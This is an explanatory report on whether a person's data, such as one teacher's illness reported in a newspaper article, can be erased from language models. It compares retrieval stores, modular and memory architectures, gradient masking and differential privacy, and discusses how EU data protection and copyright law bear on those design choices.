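Information in a store is easier to read than anything in the weights until somebody deletes it. A RAG store contains the newspaper article word for word, and a user may be able to get the assistant to repeat it. Even in a kNN-LM store, which pairs lists of numbers with single tokens, the tokens form the original text if the entries are in order.

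An LMLM database could be even more revealing because it sorts facts by person and relation. Anyone with access could list everything it holds about Ines, or everyone whose recorded illness is lymphoma. In *Google Spain*, the Court of Justice worried about search results that gave a structured overview of a person's life, and this database would already contain such overviews. The company would have to protect it far more carefully than an ordinary collection of web pages.

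Publishing the store would also create the same problem as publishing the weights, since nobody can delete a record from other people's copies. A developer could avoid this by releasing only the weights and running the store on its own servers. Deleting a record once would then remove it for everyone who uses the hosted store.

These measures don't help if the assistant can search the live web. Ponkshe and colleagues got better answers from a commercial search service than from their own stored collections, so developers have good reason to offer web search. Even if the company deleted every record about Ines and the model's weights contained nothing about her, the landlord could still get the diagnosis from the newspaper's website through the assistant, unless the company also stopped it from fetching that page.

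### From small experiments to large models

The designs that keep facts out of the weights most thoroughly have so far been among the smallest. Zhao and colleagues' largest LMLM trained from scratch had 382 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Training it took at most eight days on a single H100 chip, or 192 chip-hours, compared with 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama. RETRO reached at least 7 billion parameters, but its weights still learn facts.

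As far as public information shows, no frontier developer pretrains its models to leave facts out of the weights. Ponkshe and colleagues write that developers typically add search only after pretraining, when the model has already learned to predict text without it.

Lookups also slow a model down. Feldman and colleagues found that Co-LMLM took 2.2 milliseconds to prepare a query, while a version that wrote its questions out in words took 28.6 milliseconds. Over an answer with 50 lookups, that adds about 0.1 seconds for Co-LMLM and 1.4 seconds for the other version, not counting the search itself. These times are for a 360-million-parameter model, and a larger one would take longer for each step.

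Fine-tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, is another obstacle. Co-LMLM finds its records by comparing its internal representations with ones it saved earlier, and fine-tuning changes the representations it produces. Feldman and colleagues have not yet worked out how to adapt the index of saved representations after fine-tuning. Commercial developers fine-tune their models extensively before release and often update them afterwards, so they would need a solution before they could use this design.

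## Can facts be confined to removable parts of the model?

Some researchers keep knowledge inside the model rather than in an external store, but put it in separate weights that a developer can switch off or delete without changing the rest. If the information about Ines's illness were only in those weights, nobody would have to search for it among billions of others. Deleting them would also remove any other knowledge they held.

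### Memory slots

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced a few of a language model's feed-forward layers with a large table of keys and values, all learned in training. For each token, the software compares a query, calculated from the text so far, with the keys and picks the *k* best matches. The layer's output is a mixture of their values:

*y* = *s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + … + *sₖvₖ*

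The shares *s* add up to 1, and closer matches get larger shares. A method from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) keeps the search fast even in huge tables by splitting each key into two halves.

Training on the article about Ines changes only the slots that the software picks. This could help with erasure, but there are far too few slots for each to belong to one person. The largest table had 64 million slots, and the model trained on a trillion tokens. Even if each token had changed only one slot, the average slot would have been changed by about 16,000 tokens.

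Meta's researchers built these layers for efficiency. With the largest table, a 1.3-billion-parameter model came close to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions, using a tenth of the computation. But the model still has ordinary layers, which can also learn facts.

Deleting a single fact is easy if a memory stores facts by addition. In *Kathleen Remembers* (2026), a model reads a passage with five invented facts and adds a pattern for each one to a list of numbers. To erase a fact, the software recalculates its pattern from the text and subtracts it. Recall of that fact fell from 82.5% to 4.3%, roughly the level of guessing, and the model could still recall the other four. However, this memory holds only what the model is currently reading. In training, an article's effect on each weight depends on the values of all the weights at that moment, and every later step builds on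 the result, so nobody can simply subtract the article's effect afterwards.

### Memory blocks for groups of documents

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple tied parts of a model to groups of similar documents. They used software to sort 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeat the split twice more. A group at any level can have its own block of weights. A small "anchor" model is always active, and for each document or question the software adds the blocks of the closest groups. Training on a document changes only the anchor and the blocks added for that document.

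The largest version had a 1.4-billion-parameter anchor and a memory bank of 21 billion parameters, of which it used 153 million at a time. It scored 54.9% on tests of specific knowledge, compared with 51.3% when it used a single all-purpose block of the same size.

Pouransari and colleagues suggest that a developer could remove data by deleting blocks, although they write that privacy is "not the focus" of their work. In their one preliminary test, a version with a 410-million-parameter anchor gave a chemical element's correct atomic number 70% of the time. Accuracy fell to 20% when they blocked the one-sixteenth of the memory bank that best matched the question.

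The blocks therefore hold much of this knowledge, but a sixteenth of the bank covers about 200 million documents, and even the smallest blocks in that version cover about 780,000 each. Deleting the smallest block for Ines's article would affect all the documents it covers, and the larger blocks above it could still hold traces of the article. The anchor could too, since it had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens before the researchers added the memory. They used this order because it worked better than training both together from the start.

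### A table indexed by phrases

Engram, a memory from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, comes closest to having an entry for a person's name. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it takes the last two and the last three tokens of the text and applies a hash function, a fixed formula that turns them into row numbers in large tables. Each row holds numbers learned in training. A gate then determines how much of the retrieved memory *e* the model uses:

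α = sigmoid(*h* · *We* / √*d*)

*h* represents the text so far, *W* is a learned grid of weights, *d* is the length of the lists being compared, and the sigmoid function converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The software rescales both lists before comparing them. If the memory fits the context, α is close to 1. In sample sentences, the gate opened on names such as "Alexander the Great".

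A developer could calculate which rows belong to "Ines Maurer" and set them to zero. But unrelated phrases share rows, because the system's roughly 99,000 tokens allow almost 10 billion pairs, while the largest table in one set of experiments had 10 million rows. The name also maps to the same rows whether it refers to the teacher or to someone else, while "the teacher who had cancer" maps to different ones. A four-token name, like Hamburg's example "Mia Müller", is too long for a single lookup.

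Cheng and colleagues switched off all of the memory in a 27-billion-parameter model. The model kept 81–93% of its reading comprehension scores but only 29–44% of its factual knowledge scores. So most of the factual knowledge depended on the memory, but a good deal may still be in the other weights. The researchers caution that the model had never trained without its memory, which could distort the results.

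No published test appears to show that deleting entries from any of these three memories removes one person's data. Developers may still adopt them for other reasons, such as better performance. The 27-billion-parameter model with Engram outscored a model of the same size that used the same amount of computing, by 60.4% to 57.4% on a broad knowledge test and by 55.9% to 50.9% on a set of reasoning tasks.

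### One expert for each data source

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their feed-forward layers consist of several parallel networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data, so no expert corresponds to a particular source.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, changed this so that organisations could contribute to a model without handing over their data. The project, led by the Allen Institute for AI, works as follows:

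1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public web text.
2. Each data owner copies that model's feed-forward layers and trains only the copy on its own data. The public version runs alongside it with its weights frozen, so that the two learn to work together.
3. The developer combines all the copies into one model, with a router entry for each.

To leave out a source, the developer drops its expert and its router entry. No other weights have trained on that source, so this is exact unlearning for a whole source. (The removal is no longer exact if the developer uses an optional last step, which adjusts all the router entries together.)

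The largest FlexOlmo model has 37 billion parameters and eight experts, one for public text and seven for sources such as news, Reddit posts and academic papers. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks stayed largely the same. The drop in news writing was probably modest, because the public model alone scored 76.0 on that task and the complete model scored 80.7.

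Keeping the sources apart lowers quality somewhat. In a smaller comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 points across a range of tests. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the same data scored 51.5 but needed twice the computation. The ordinary model scored 46.3 when limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo, and therefore to half the data.

FlexOlmo doesn't prevent memorisation. The combined model reproduced 0.7% of documents from the mathematics collection almost word for word when given their first 32 tokens, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on that collection. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of private data use differential privacy when they train their experts.

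This design is close to ideal for a newspaper that wants to withdraw its whole archive. But Ines wants only one article removed, and deleting the news expert would also remove what the model learned from the other articles.

### Steering what each weight learns

Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, trains on all the data at once but controls which weights each text can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, much of it at Anthropic. It adds a factor *m* to the ordinary training step:

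*w* ← *w* − η · *m* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Suppose a developer wants to be able to remove biology. It sets aside a small share of the weights for that subject and treats three kinds of text differently:

- For text labelled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but *m* is 0 for all the general weights. Only the biology weights change.
- For some of the text labelled as other subjects, the software switches the biology weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
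- All remaining text trains the whole model in the usual way, including any biology that nobody has labelled.

After training, the developer sets the biology weights to zero.

Most of the knowledge in unlabelled biology text stays out of the general weights. Once the biology weights have learned something useful, they also help to predict this text, which reduces the error on it and leaves less for the general weights to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

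Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge remains after removal when some of the relevant text is unlabelled. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest in the comparison was still tiny.

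Absorption is the main advantage over data filtering, which leaves the labelled text out of the training data. A filter does nothing about the text it misses. Shilov and colleagues compared the two on English Wikipedia with a 254-million-parameter model, where biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. At any given level of general knowledge, masking removed more biology knowledge than either a filter for biology articles or a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

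The removal also held up well against further training on biology. The masked model needed 350 training steps to match an ordinary model, the same as with the strict filter. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's representations of a subject, needed 50.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build several removable modules into one model, mainly so that developers can withhold dangerous knowledge from some users. An 800-million-parameter model had one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which a developer could switch on or off separately. In tests with models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had much the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data.

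Another experiment in the same paper used up to 20 modules in a small model trained on children's stories, with one story topic per module. The modules stayed separate, but the model's general performance only matched that of an ordinary model that had completed about 88% of its training.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters. However, it steers new behaviour into adapters attached to an already trained model and does not move the facts stored in the original weights.

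### Sinks for memorised text

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried to separate memorised passages, whatever their subject, from general language ability. They first tested a simple form of gradient masking that let repeated texts change only certain neurons (the individual units of a feed-forward layer). The model learned general skills less well because the rest of it could no longer learn from those texts. Removing the neurons also made the model worse, because the rest of it had come to depend on them. Shilov and colleagues probably avoided much of this second problem by training the general weights with the removable ones switched off.

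Ghosal and colleagues' own method gives every document an identification number, which determines which "sink" neurons are active while the model trains on it. The shared neurons learn from every document. Suppose the article about Ines appears 24 times in the training data. Between two appearances, millions of other texts partly overwrite what the shared neurons memorised from it. The article's sink neurons are active for fewer other texts, so they keep more of its wording, and the shared neurons then relearn less of it when it reappears. After training, the developer removes all the sink neurons.

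In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method at least halved the gap between how well the models predicted repeated stories and new ones, without hurting their general performance. It still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong number, but much less well when 50% did.

Ines would not need to make a request, because the developer would remove the sinks before releasing the model. That could also help the developer meet the EDPB's test for an anonymous model. But about half of the memorised content may remain. The method also targets wording rather than facts. If 24 websites each reported Ines's illness in their own words, the articles would get different numbers, and the model would store the fact they have in common in the shared neurons, as it does with general knowledge.

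### One person is much smaller than a subject

The researchers removed very large parts compared with what Ines is asking for:

| Design | Part removed in a test | Training text behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Pouransari and colleagues | A sixteenth of the memory bank | About 200 million documents |
| Shi and colleagues | The news expert | 50 billion tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | About 137 million tokens |
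| Roland and colleagues | One technical subject | About 40 million tokens |
| Ines's request | – | One article, about 530 tokens |

The smallest of these parts learned from about 75,000 times as much text as the newspaper article contains.

The developer also has to choose the subjects or sources before training, but Ines made her request after a landlord had used the finished model. A developer can add an expert to FlexOlmo later, but adding one doesn't move anything out of the existing experts.

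A person's details also don't belong to a single subject. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) defines removing a person as removing all the facts about them, and gives the actor Jackie Chan's profession, birthplace and films as examples. In Ines's case, a model divided by subject might store facts about her job in an education module, her lymphoma in a medical one and the charity run in a sports one.

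Giving each person their own module would take little storage. By the earlier estimate, fewer than 500 parameters can hold the article, so a million people with 1,000 parameters each would need a billion. But the developer would have to know in advance who these people are and which texts are about them. Absorption may not work at this scale either, because a module that has learned from a single article may be of little help in predicting other texts about Ines. The experiments used at most 20 modules, each with far more text to learn from than one article.

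### A module for people

A developer could instead put everything about individuals into one module and remove it before releasing the model. Nobody would have to ask for erasure, and people who don't know the model holds information about them would benefit too.

Facts about people are hard to confine because people appear in almost every kind of text. Most history and news is about what particular people did, and a model that can explain radioactivity will usually have learned about Marie Curie too. Biology was less than 4% of the Wikipedia text, and a "people" label would cover far more. Cloud and colleagues found that the damage to a model's other abilities grew with the amount of text they routed. If most articles could change only the people module, the general weights would also have little left to learn from.

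Limiting the module to facts about private individuals would make it much smaller, but the developer would still have to work out who is a private individual, as with an external store for such facts.

Training could also route single words instead of whole documents. In the sentence "Ines Maurer is recovering from lymphoma", only the last word would be limited to the people module, and the general weights could learn from the rest. Cloud and colleagues have routed individual words, and limited memory language models already depend on software that marks facts in training text. Combining the two seems feasible, but nobody appears to have tried it.

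An experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that a module might take in related information that the developer did not route to it. They trained a 303-million-parameter model so that the word "California" could affect only one position in the model's internal lists of numbers. Afterwards, that position was also associated with Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. A people module might likewise take in other mentions of Ines, which would help her. But if the developer routed the word "lymphoma" whenever it described a private person's illness, the module might also take in general knowledge about lymphoma. Removing the module would then make the model worse at answering medical questions.

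### Retraining one part instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep a removable part and retrain it without the article. FlexOlmo seems best suited to this. Training its public model on a trillion tokens took three days on 512 chips. Each expert trains on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth as many, so retraining one on the same chips would take perhaps four to eight hours, including the extra time needed to run the frozen public expert alongside it. Even for a much larger model, a developer could probably retrain the news expert every month, leaving out all the articles that people had asked it to remove.

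SISA also limits retraining to one part, but its models share nothing, whereas FlexOlmo's experts build on a common public model.

That common model is also the weak point, because Shi and colleagues used a classifier to separate news from other web text, and any news page the classifier missed went into the public training data. If the article about Ines was among them, retraining the news expert would not remove what the common model had learned from it. As with full retraining, the developer would also have to repeat any fine-tuning, which for a commercial assistant could easily take longer than retraining the expert.

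## Is the law pushing developers to separate knowledge from the model?

There is little sign so far that the law is pushing developers to keep facts about people in a store separate from the model. They would have a strong reason to do so if they had to honour every valid erasure request in full, because deleting a record from a store costs almost nothing, while retraining a large model costs tens of millions of dollars. Data protection law does give organisations that use language models a reason to favour retrieval, but it has mostly pushed the developers that train the models towards filtering training data, limiting memorisation and keeping better records.

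### What would have to be true

Erasure law favours separation only under four conditions:

- The weights contain personal data in the legal sense. This probably holds for large models trained on the open web.
- Blocking an answer is not enough. This often fails, because the CNIL accepts filters when retraining would be disproportionate, and the Council's version of the Digital Omnibus would sometimes allow them too.
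- Authorities are likely to act. No known European decision has required a company to retrain or delete a leading language model.
- Separation costs little in capability. Nobody knows whether this holds for large models, because researchers have tested the most thorough designs only on small ones.

Blocking matters most, because a developer that can satisfy the law with a filter has little reason to redesign its model.

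### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the most it could pay is €400 million. If an option costs *c* a year and leaves a yearly probability *q* of a fine *F*, its expected cost is

*c* + *q* × *F*

The figures below are invented, except for €60 million, which is near the middle of the earlier estimate for retraining Llama 3.1 405B. Separation costs €20 million in engineering and makes the assistant slightly worse, so the company loses 1% of its sales.

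| Option | Yearly cost | Chance of the maximum fine | Expected fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking answers | €2 million | 5% | €20 million | €22 million |
| Retraining once a year | €60 million | 1% | €4 million | €64 million |
| Separation | €120 million | 1% | €4 million | €124 million |

Blocking is easily the cheapest option. Retraining would become cheaper only if the chance of a fine for blocking exceeded 15.5%, and separation only if it exceeded 30.5%. If separation lost no sales, its total cost would fall to €24 million, and it would be cheaper than blocking once the chance of a fine passed 5.5%. The quality of the separated model therefore affects the choice more than any plausible change in enforcement.

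The maximum fine is also a high estimate. The Garante's annulled fine against OpenAI was only €15 million. A developer certain to be fined that amount every year would pay €17 million in total for blocking, which is less than the engineering cost of separation. Retraining may also cost much less than €60 million if the developer trains a new model from scratch every year anyway.

Losing a market would cost the company more than a fine. If it earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a three-month suspension would cost it €500 million. A credible threat of suspension could change the developer's choice even if the authority never fined anyone.

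For a small developer with a turnover of €100 million, however, the engineering would cost €20 million, which is a fifth of its turnover and the same as the maximum fine. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank report that Amazon, Apple and Microsoft supported, finds that the GDPR's largely fixed compliance costs fall hardest on smaller firms and independent AI developers.

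### German authorities see advantages in retrieval

The closest thing to official encouragement is guidance on retrieval from the DSK, the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities. *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) describes an ideal system in which every fact in an answer comes from an organisation's own documents and the model only supplies the language. The DSK acknowledges in a footnote that real systems don't always achieve this, because facts from the model's weights can also enter the answer.

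The authorities see several advantages. An organisation can access an entry in the store directly, so it can correct one person's data, disclose them on request or delete them when a retention period ends. It can also control which employees see which documents, which it can't do for facts in the weights. A clinic could therefore use retrieval even for health data if it meets the law's other requirements. Because the model no longer has to contain many facts, the clinic could also choose a smaller one, which may have memorised less about people, and run it on its own computers.

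But adding a store removes nothing from the model. The DSK says that an unlawfully trained model is still unlawfully trained, and that erasing data from the weights is as hard as before. Retrieval can also create a new problem. If the clinic's store supplies Ines's appointment dates, the model might combine them with something it memorised about the charity run, and the answer might not show that it had. The authorities also say that web search regularly fails the checks on lawfulness and accuracy that they expect for outside sources.

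Retrieval can help an organisation legally. If the organisation's interests don't outweigh those of the people concerned, it can examine whether retrieval lowers the risks enough to change the balance. The DSK says that retrieval, depending on its design, may count as one of several mitigating measures under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024.

However, that benefit goes mainly to the organisation running the system. The developer that trained the model on Ines's newspaper article gains nothing when a clinic adds a store. The guidance could still influence developers if enough customers asked for small models that retain little information about people.

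### Why companies use retrieval

Companies had other reasons to adopt retrieval. It lets an assistant use the company's private documents or documents newer than its training data, show its sources, and take in new facts without a training run. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025), from the German digital industry association BVDW, promotes retrieval as a way to get precise answers while a company keeps full control of its documents. *AI in a nutshell 1*, from Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD), points out that retrieval makes data sources easier to adapt or exchange.

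Lawyers see retrieval's effect on privacy as mixed. Osborne Clarke's *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025) lists accuracy, transparency and lawfulness among the benefits, but security and transfers to third parties among the risks. A company that cared only about data protection might not choose retrieval.

If developers were adopting retrieval to comply with erasure law, they would also keep the same facts out of the model's weights. No leading developer is known to do so.

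Some researchers have the law in mind. Bourtoule and colleagues presented SISA as a response to the right to be forgotten, and Min and colleagues suggested that SILO could help developers comply with the GDPR and American copyright law. But Meta's and Apple's researchers had other aims for their memory designs. Legal motives are more common in university research than in the designs large companies have published.

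No leading developer appears to have said publicly that erasure law made it move facts out of the weights. The nearest example is a Google model that limits what the weights can learn from any one text. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) say in *VaultGemma* that their main motive was to speed up research into private AI, and they name no law. In a footnote, they say they don't mean to imply that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. The footnote looks like a precaution against legal claims, and it suggests that the dispute over weights has at least affected how developers describe their models.

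### The anonymity test rewards less memorisation

Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous if people are very unlikely to get personal data out of it. A developer can work towards that by changing the training data or the training method, without building a separate knowledge store.

**Deduplication** removes repeated text, which models are most likely to memorise. Software can cut each document into short overlapping word sequences and compare two documents by the share of sequences they have in common:

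*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

*A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in the two documents. If two copies of the article about Ines contain 400 different sequences between them and share 380, *J* is 0.95, and the developer can drop one copy. But if a website reported her illness in its own words, that version might score close to zero, so it would stay.

**Filtering** removes personal data before training. It works well for email addresses and phone numbers, which follow fixed patterns, but the sentence about Ines's lymphoma has no such pattern. To remove that sentence, a filter would have to recognise that it describes a private person's health, while leaving other text about the disease in place.

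**Differential privacy** offers a mathematical guarantee. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in only one piece of text, and *A* the training procedure. Training is differentially private if, for every set *M* of possible models,

P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *M*] ≤ e^ε × P[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *M*] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, guarantees an ε of at most 2 for each piece of 1,024 tokens, with a negligible δ. Since e² is about 7.4, training on one such piece can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. Suppose that, averaged over possible training runs, a model that never saw the article would answer "lymphoma" once in 1,000 times. A model trained on the article could give that answer at most about 7.4 times in 1,000.

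The software separately calculates how each piece of text would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. Each VaultGemma training step used about 518,000 pieces of text. The noise hides the effect of a single article but not patterns that many texts share.

The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition, because it treats each copy as a separate piece. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times. At seven copies, the factor rises from e² to e¹⁴ (more than a million), and the guarantee offers practically no protection. In practice, Sinha and colleagues detected no memorisation when they gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They did detect memorisation in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

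Differential privacy made VaultGemma much weaker. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 39.1% compared with 61.0%. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefits from newer training methods, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap.

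A model that has not learned a fact may also invent one. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on recent Wikipedia articles and measured the share of its claims that the original articles supported. For articles about AI, this share was 37.7% with ordinary training, 33.8% with differentially private training at ε = 16, and 31.6% at the stricter ε = 8. Only the drop from 37.7% to 31.6% was statistically significant. Privately trained models learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the training data.

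That suits Ines's request for erasure, since her illness appears in one article, but it doesn't stop the model from making up a different illness for her. The developer would have reduced the leaking of personal data but increased the output of false personal data, which is also a problem under the GDPR.

Differential privacy could still lead developers to separate knowledge from the model. VaultGemma's score was 72% lower than Gemma 3's on general knowledge but only 36% lower on common sense, and a separate store can supply missing knowledge. If authorities insisted on anonymous models, developers might add retrieval to models trained with differential privacy, even though the anonymity test includes no requirement about stores.

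### What the EDPB asks of companies that scrape the web

The EDPB's most recent advice to developers concerns how they collect their data. It adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) on 7 July and took comments until 30 October.

The EDPB recommends that, before collecting anything, developers consider synthetic data, set precise criteria for what they collect, and exclude certain kinds of data. They should avoid websites that clearly object to scraping or that typically contain certain types of data. After collection, they can filter out personal data that follow recognisable patterns and, where feasible, anonymise the rest or replace names with codes. The EDPB also recommends reliable sources and timestamps, which would help a model distinguish Ines's past illness from her present health.

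Such measures, along with deleting personal data early and limiting memorisation, can help a developer rely on legitimate interests. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, developers that take these steps are significantly more likely to pass the balancing test. REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* states that developers that take none of them cannot rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB's summary recommends neither a separate store nor a removable part of the model.

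*Regulating the Irreversible* (Privacy World, 2026), by lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, finds a gap in the EDPB's reasoning. The EDPB's draft applies to AI training the flexibility over sensitive data that the Court of Justice gave search engines, as the Cologne court did in Meta's case. The lawyers object that a search engine can remove a result for one person and prove it has done so, but a developer cannot do this with a trained model. Filters only hide the data, so the lawyers argue that the balancing test ends up measuring the developer's effort instead of the effect on people.

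Their argument also makes a good case for separation, although they don't use it that way. A developer that kept health data about private individuals only in a store outside the model could remove Ines's entry on request and show that it was gone. The developer would then have a much better claim to the flexibility that search engines have. If the EDPB accepted that reasoning in its final guidelines, developers would get a legal benefit from separation that the draft doesn't offer.

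### Copyright pushes harder, in another direction

Copyright claims have cost developers far more than data protection fines. The author Andrea Bartz and two others sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but downloading and keeping pirated ones was not. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work without proof of harm. The class action covered 482,460 works, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the theoretical maximum at $72 billion.

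Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, nearly a hundred times the Garante's annulled fine. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By then, authors and publishers had claimed payment for 91.3% of the works.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries, and all copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. Anthropic may keep the copies it scanned from books. The destruction clause does not mention models. Anthropic stated in the agreement that neither library was in the training data of its commercially released language models, so there was less reason to demand that it destroy a model. Rights holders can still sue over the output of Anthropic's models.

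This gives developers a strong reason to record where their data came from and to buy licences. Wolters Kluwer expects some companies to sign licences they don't strictly need to avoid lawsuits. In *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, Andrews quotes a lawyer who warns that a company might have to destroy a whole model if it can't extract data from it.

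Licences could push developers towards separation more directly than erasure law does. The head of the Authors Guild told Andrews that writers want contracts to also govern how long developers may train on their work. If a publisher's licence required a developer to stop using its books after five years, the developer would need a way to remove them. A separate store for each publisher, or a separate expert as in FlexOlmo, would work well, but dividing knowledge by owner would not help Ines.

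### Changing the data or changing the interface

The Italian and Irish interventions produced different kinds of change, mainly because of their timing. OpenAI already had a finished model when the Garante suspended ChatGPT, and it could restore the service by changing features around the model, such as notices and age checks. Meta had not yet trained on its users' posts when the Irish authority stepped in, so it could still change what the model would learn from them. The Cross-Border Data Forum lists the removal of identifying details as one of Meta's technical safeguards.

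Even Meta changed what data went into the model and what answers came out, but not, as far as is publicly known, how the model stores knowledge.

### Can the law force a new design?

CERRE concludes that compliance with the right to erasure in trained models "must be built into model design" rather than left until somebody requests erasure. The Irish Data Protection Commission also wants developers to consider data protection at the earliest stage of a product. Article 25 of the GDPR gives authorities a legal basis for this, but what it requires depends on the state of the art and the cost. Authorities would therefore struggle to demand that developers separate knowledge from the model before somebody has shown that this works in a large model. A successful demonstration could raise the standard for other developers.

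The EDPB's guidelines on blockchains offer a precedent, since a blockchain is a shared record that nobody can easily change or delete from afterwards. The April 2025 draft advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles. The EDPB adopted the final version at the July 2026 meeting that produced the scraping draft, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Moving personal data off a blockchain is relatively easy, though, because the chain can hold a reference to an ordinary database. A language model learns from the text itself, so removing people from it may make the model worse at other things.

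Critics expect developers to respond with paperwork rather than new designs. Privacy World argues that, under the EDPB's draft, compliance is closer to a "defensible record of diligence" than to a demonstrable reduction in the effect on people. A developer can document its criteria, filters and responses to requests without changing the model. The evidence so far fits this view better than the idea that the law is already forcing new designs, although records of where data came from would also help a developer that later wanted to separate that data from the model.

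Developers can also withhold a product from the EU. In the calculation above, leaving the EU would cost the large company €2 billion a year in sales, far more than the €120 million for separation, so it would have a strong reason to stay. A foreign start-up with few European customers might well withhold its product.

Exceptions for impossible deletion could even discourage developers from separating knowledge from the model. The Council's Digital Omnibus text, for example, lets developers block stray health data if deleting them is technically impossible. A developer with an ordinary model can try to use this exception, but one that has built a deletable store cannot, so the better design brings a stricter duty. Authorities could correct this by using Article 25 to ask why a developer chose a design from which it could not delete anything. None appears to have done so yet.

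## Would separated knowledge make models easier to oversee?

Erasure law alone gives developers little reason to move facts out of a model's weights and into a separate store, but they might do so if it made the model easier to oversee. An auditor can read the records in a store, see which ones the system retrieved for an answer, and check who is allowed to use them. Most of these benefits shrink if the weights also contain the same facts, and none of them reveals the model's goals.

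### Knowing where an answer came from

When the landlord asks about Ines, software can log the question, the search it triggered and the records that came back. If the newspaper article is among them, the company can tell at once that the model was given the article. If the model answers from its weights instead, there are no search records to check.

The log shows only what the model received, though. The model may still have answered from its weights rather than from the article. Many assistants also add citations, but the model writes those itself, so they are weaker evidence than the log.

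*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced the answer. If a model states Ines's illness from memory and then cites the retrieved article that also reports it, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted them without context into other documents, and asked the same questions again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if they had picked it at random. The figure was 57% for relevant documents that the model had not cited before, and 55% for documents it had cited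 for something else. The model seems to have matched words rather than checked its sources. The test assumes that the extra phrase did not change how the model worked out its answer, which they could not verify.

Experiments on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, support the same conclusion. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, asked each question once with a helpful document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones changed whether the model cited the document. Citing depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of its own answer mattered less than they had expected. A 20% boost to the parts of the model involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers, so whether the model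 cites a document can be partly independent of how it found the answer.

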